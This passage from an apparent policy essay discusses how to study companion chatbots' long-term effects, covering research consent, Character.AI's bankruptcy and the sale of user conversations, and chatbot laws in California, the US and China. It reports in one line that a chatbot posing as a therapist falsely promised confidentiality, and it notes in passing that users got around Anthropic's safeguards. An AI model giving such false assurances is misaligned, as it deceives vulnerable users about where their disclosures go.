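Other weaknesses came from the method. Since nobody could read the conversations, a badly worded question was hard to spot, and Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions for that reason. According to the appendix, if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, so they need to allow the answer "nothing notable".

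Consent would solve part of the privacy problem. Anthropic's terms for its research interviews allow it to combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude and to compare their answers across studies. A long-term panel would need similar permission, written in plain language, with a yearly reminder and an easy way to withdraw. People who confide in a chatbot also reveal things about partners and friends who haven't consented, which is another reason to give researchers labels rather than text.

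Permission also has to cover what happens if the company fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell or license its assets. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that these assets include users' private conversations. In tests by consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised that anything a user shared would stay "just between you and me".

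Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.ai. By their count, 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belong to minors. The News International (2026), in its report on the auction, writes that the company chose a bidder in early December. The bidder offered $24.7 million for the app, its models and the accounts, pending a court hearing. Participants in a long study could reasonably fear that their data would be sold too. The university should therefore hold the survey answers and the key that links them to accounts, under a contract that forbids any sale and requires the key to be deleted if the company changes hands.

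Money and legal risk create the hardest conflict of interest. OpenAI faces mental health lawsuits that a California court has combined into one proceeding, and careful evidence that ChatGPT harms some users could help the people suing it, so the company has a reason not to look for that evidence. In Anthropic's pilot, the company chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about which results to share. It withheld or edited categories covering less than 5% of the conversations in each study, mostly to avoid explaining how people got around its safeguards. That seems reasonable, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of what it removed. An independent body could choose the researchers and check the removed material, and a contract signed before the study starts could require publication whatever the result.

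### What the law requires

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts about 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. Most duties in the best-known rules concern warnings and emergencies, and would produce little evidence about slow change.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuous use that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

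Those reports will be hard to interpret. Referrals could double because more users are in crisis, because the company has more users, or because its classifier has become more sensitive. The reports also don't cover loneliness, dependence or what happened to people after the referral. Operators would learn more from the reminders if they recorded whether people then stopped chatting, and for how long.

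In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Such an inquiry can uncover unpublished internal studies, but it can only collect existing data, so it won't yield year-long results if nobody followed users for a year.

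The draft rules on human-like AI services that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 come closest to a duty to monitor slow harm. They required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product, intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companies that did this would collect the records that researchers lack. But they would also judge individuals with the kind of classifier that is wrong about most of the people it flags, and keep sensitive files on them. A law could get more evidence at less risk by requiring large operators to fund an independent panel of consenting users and publish its results every year.
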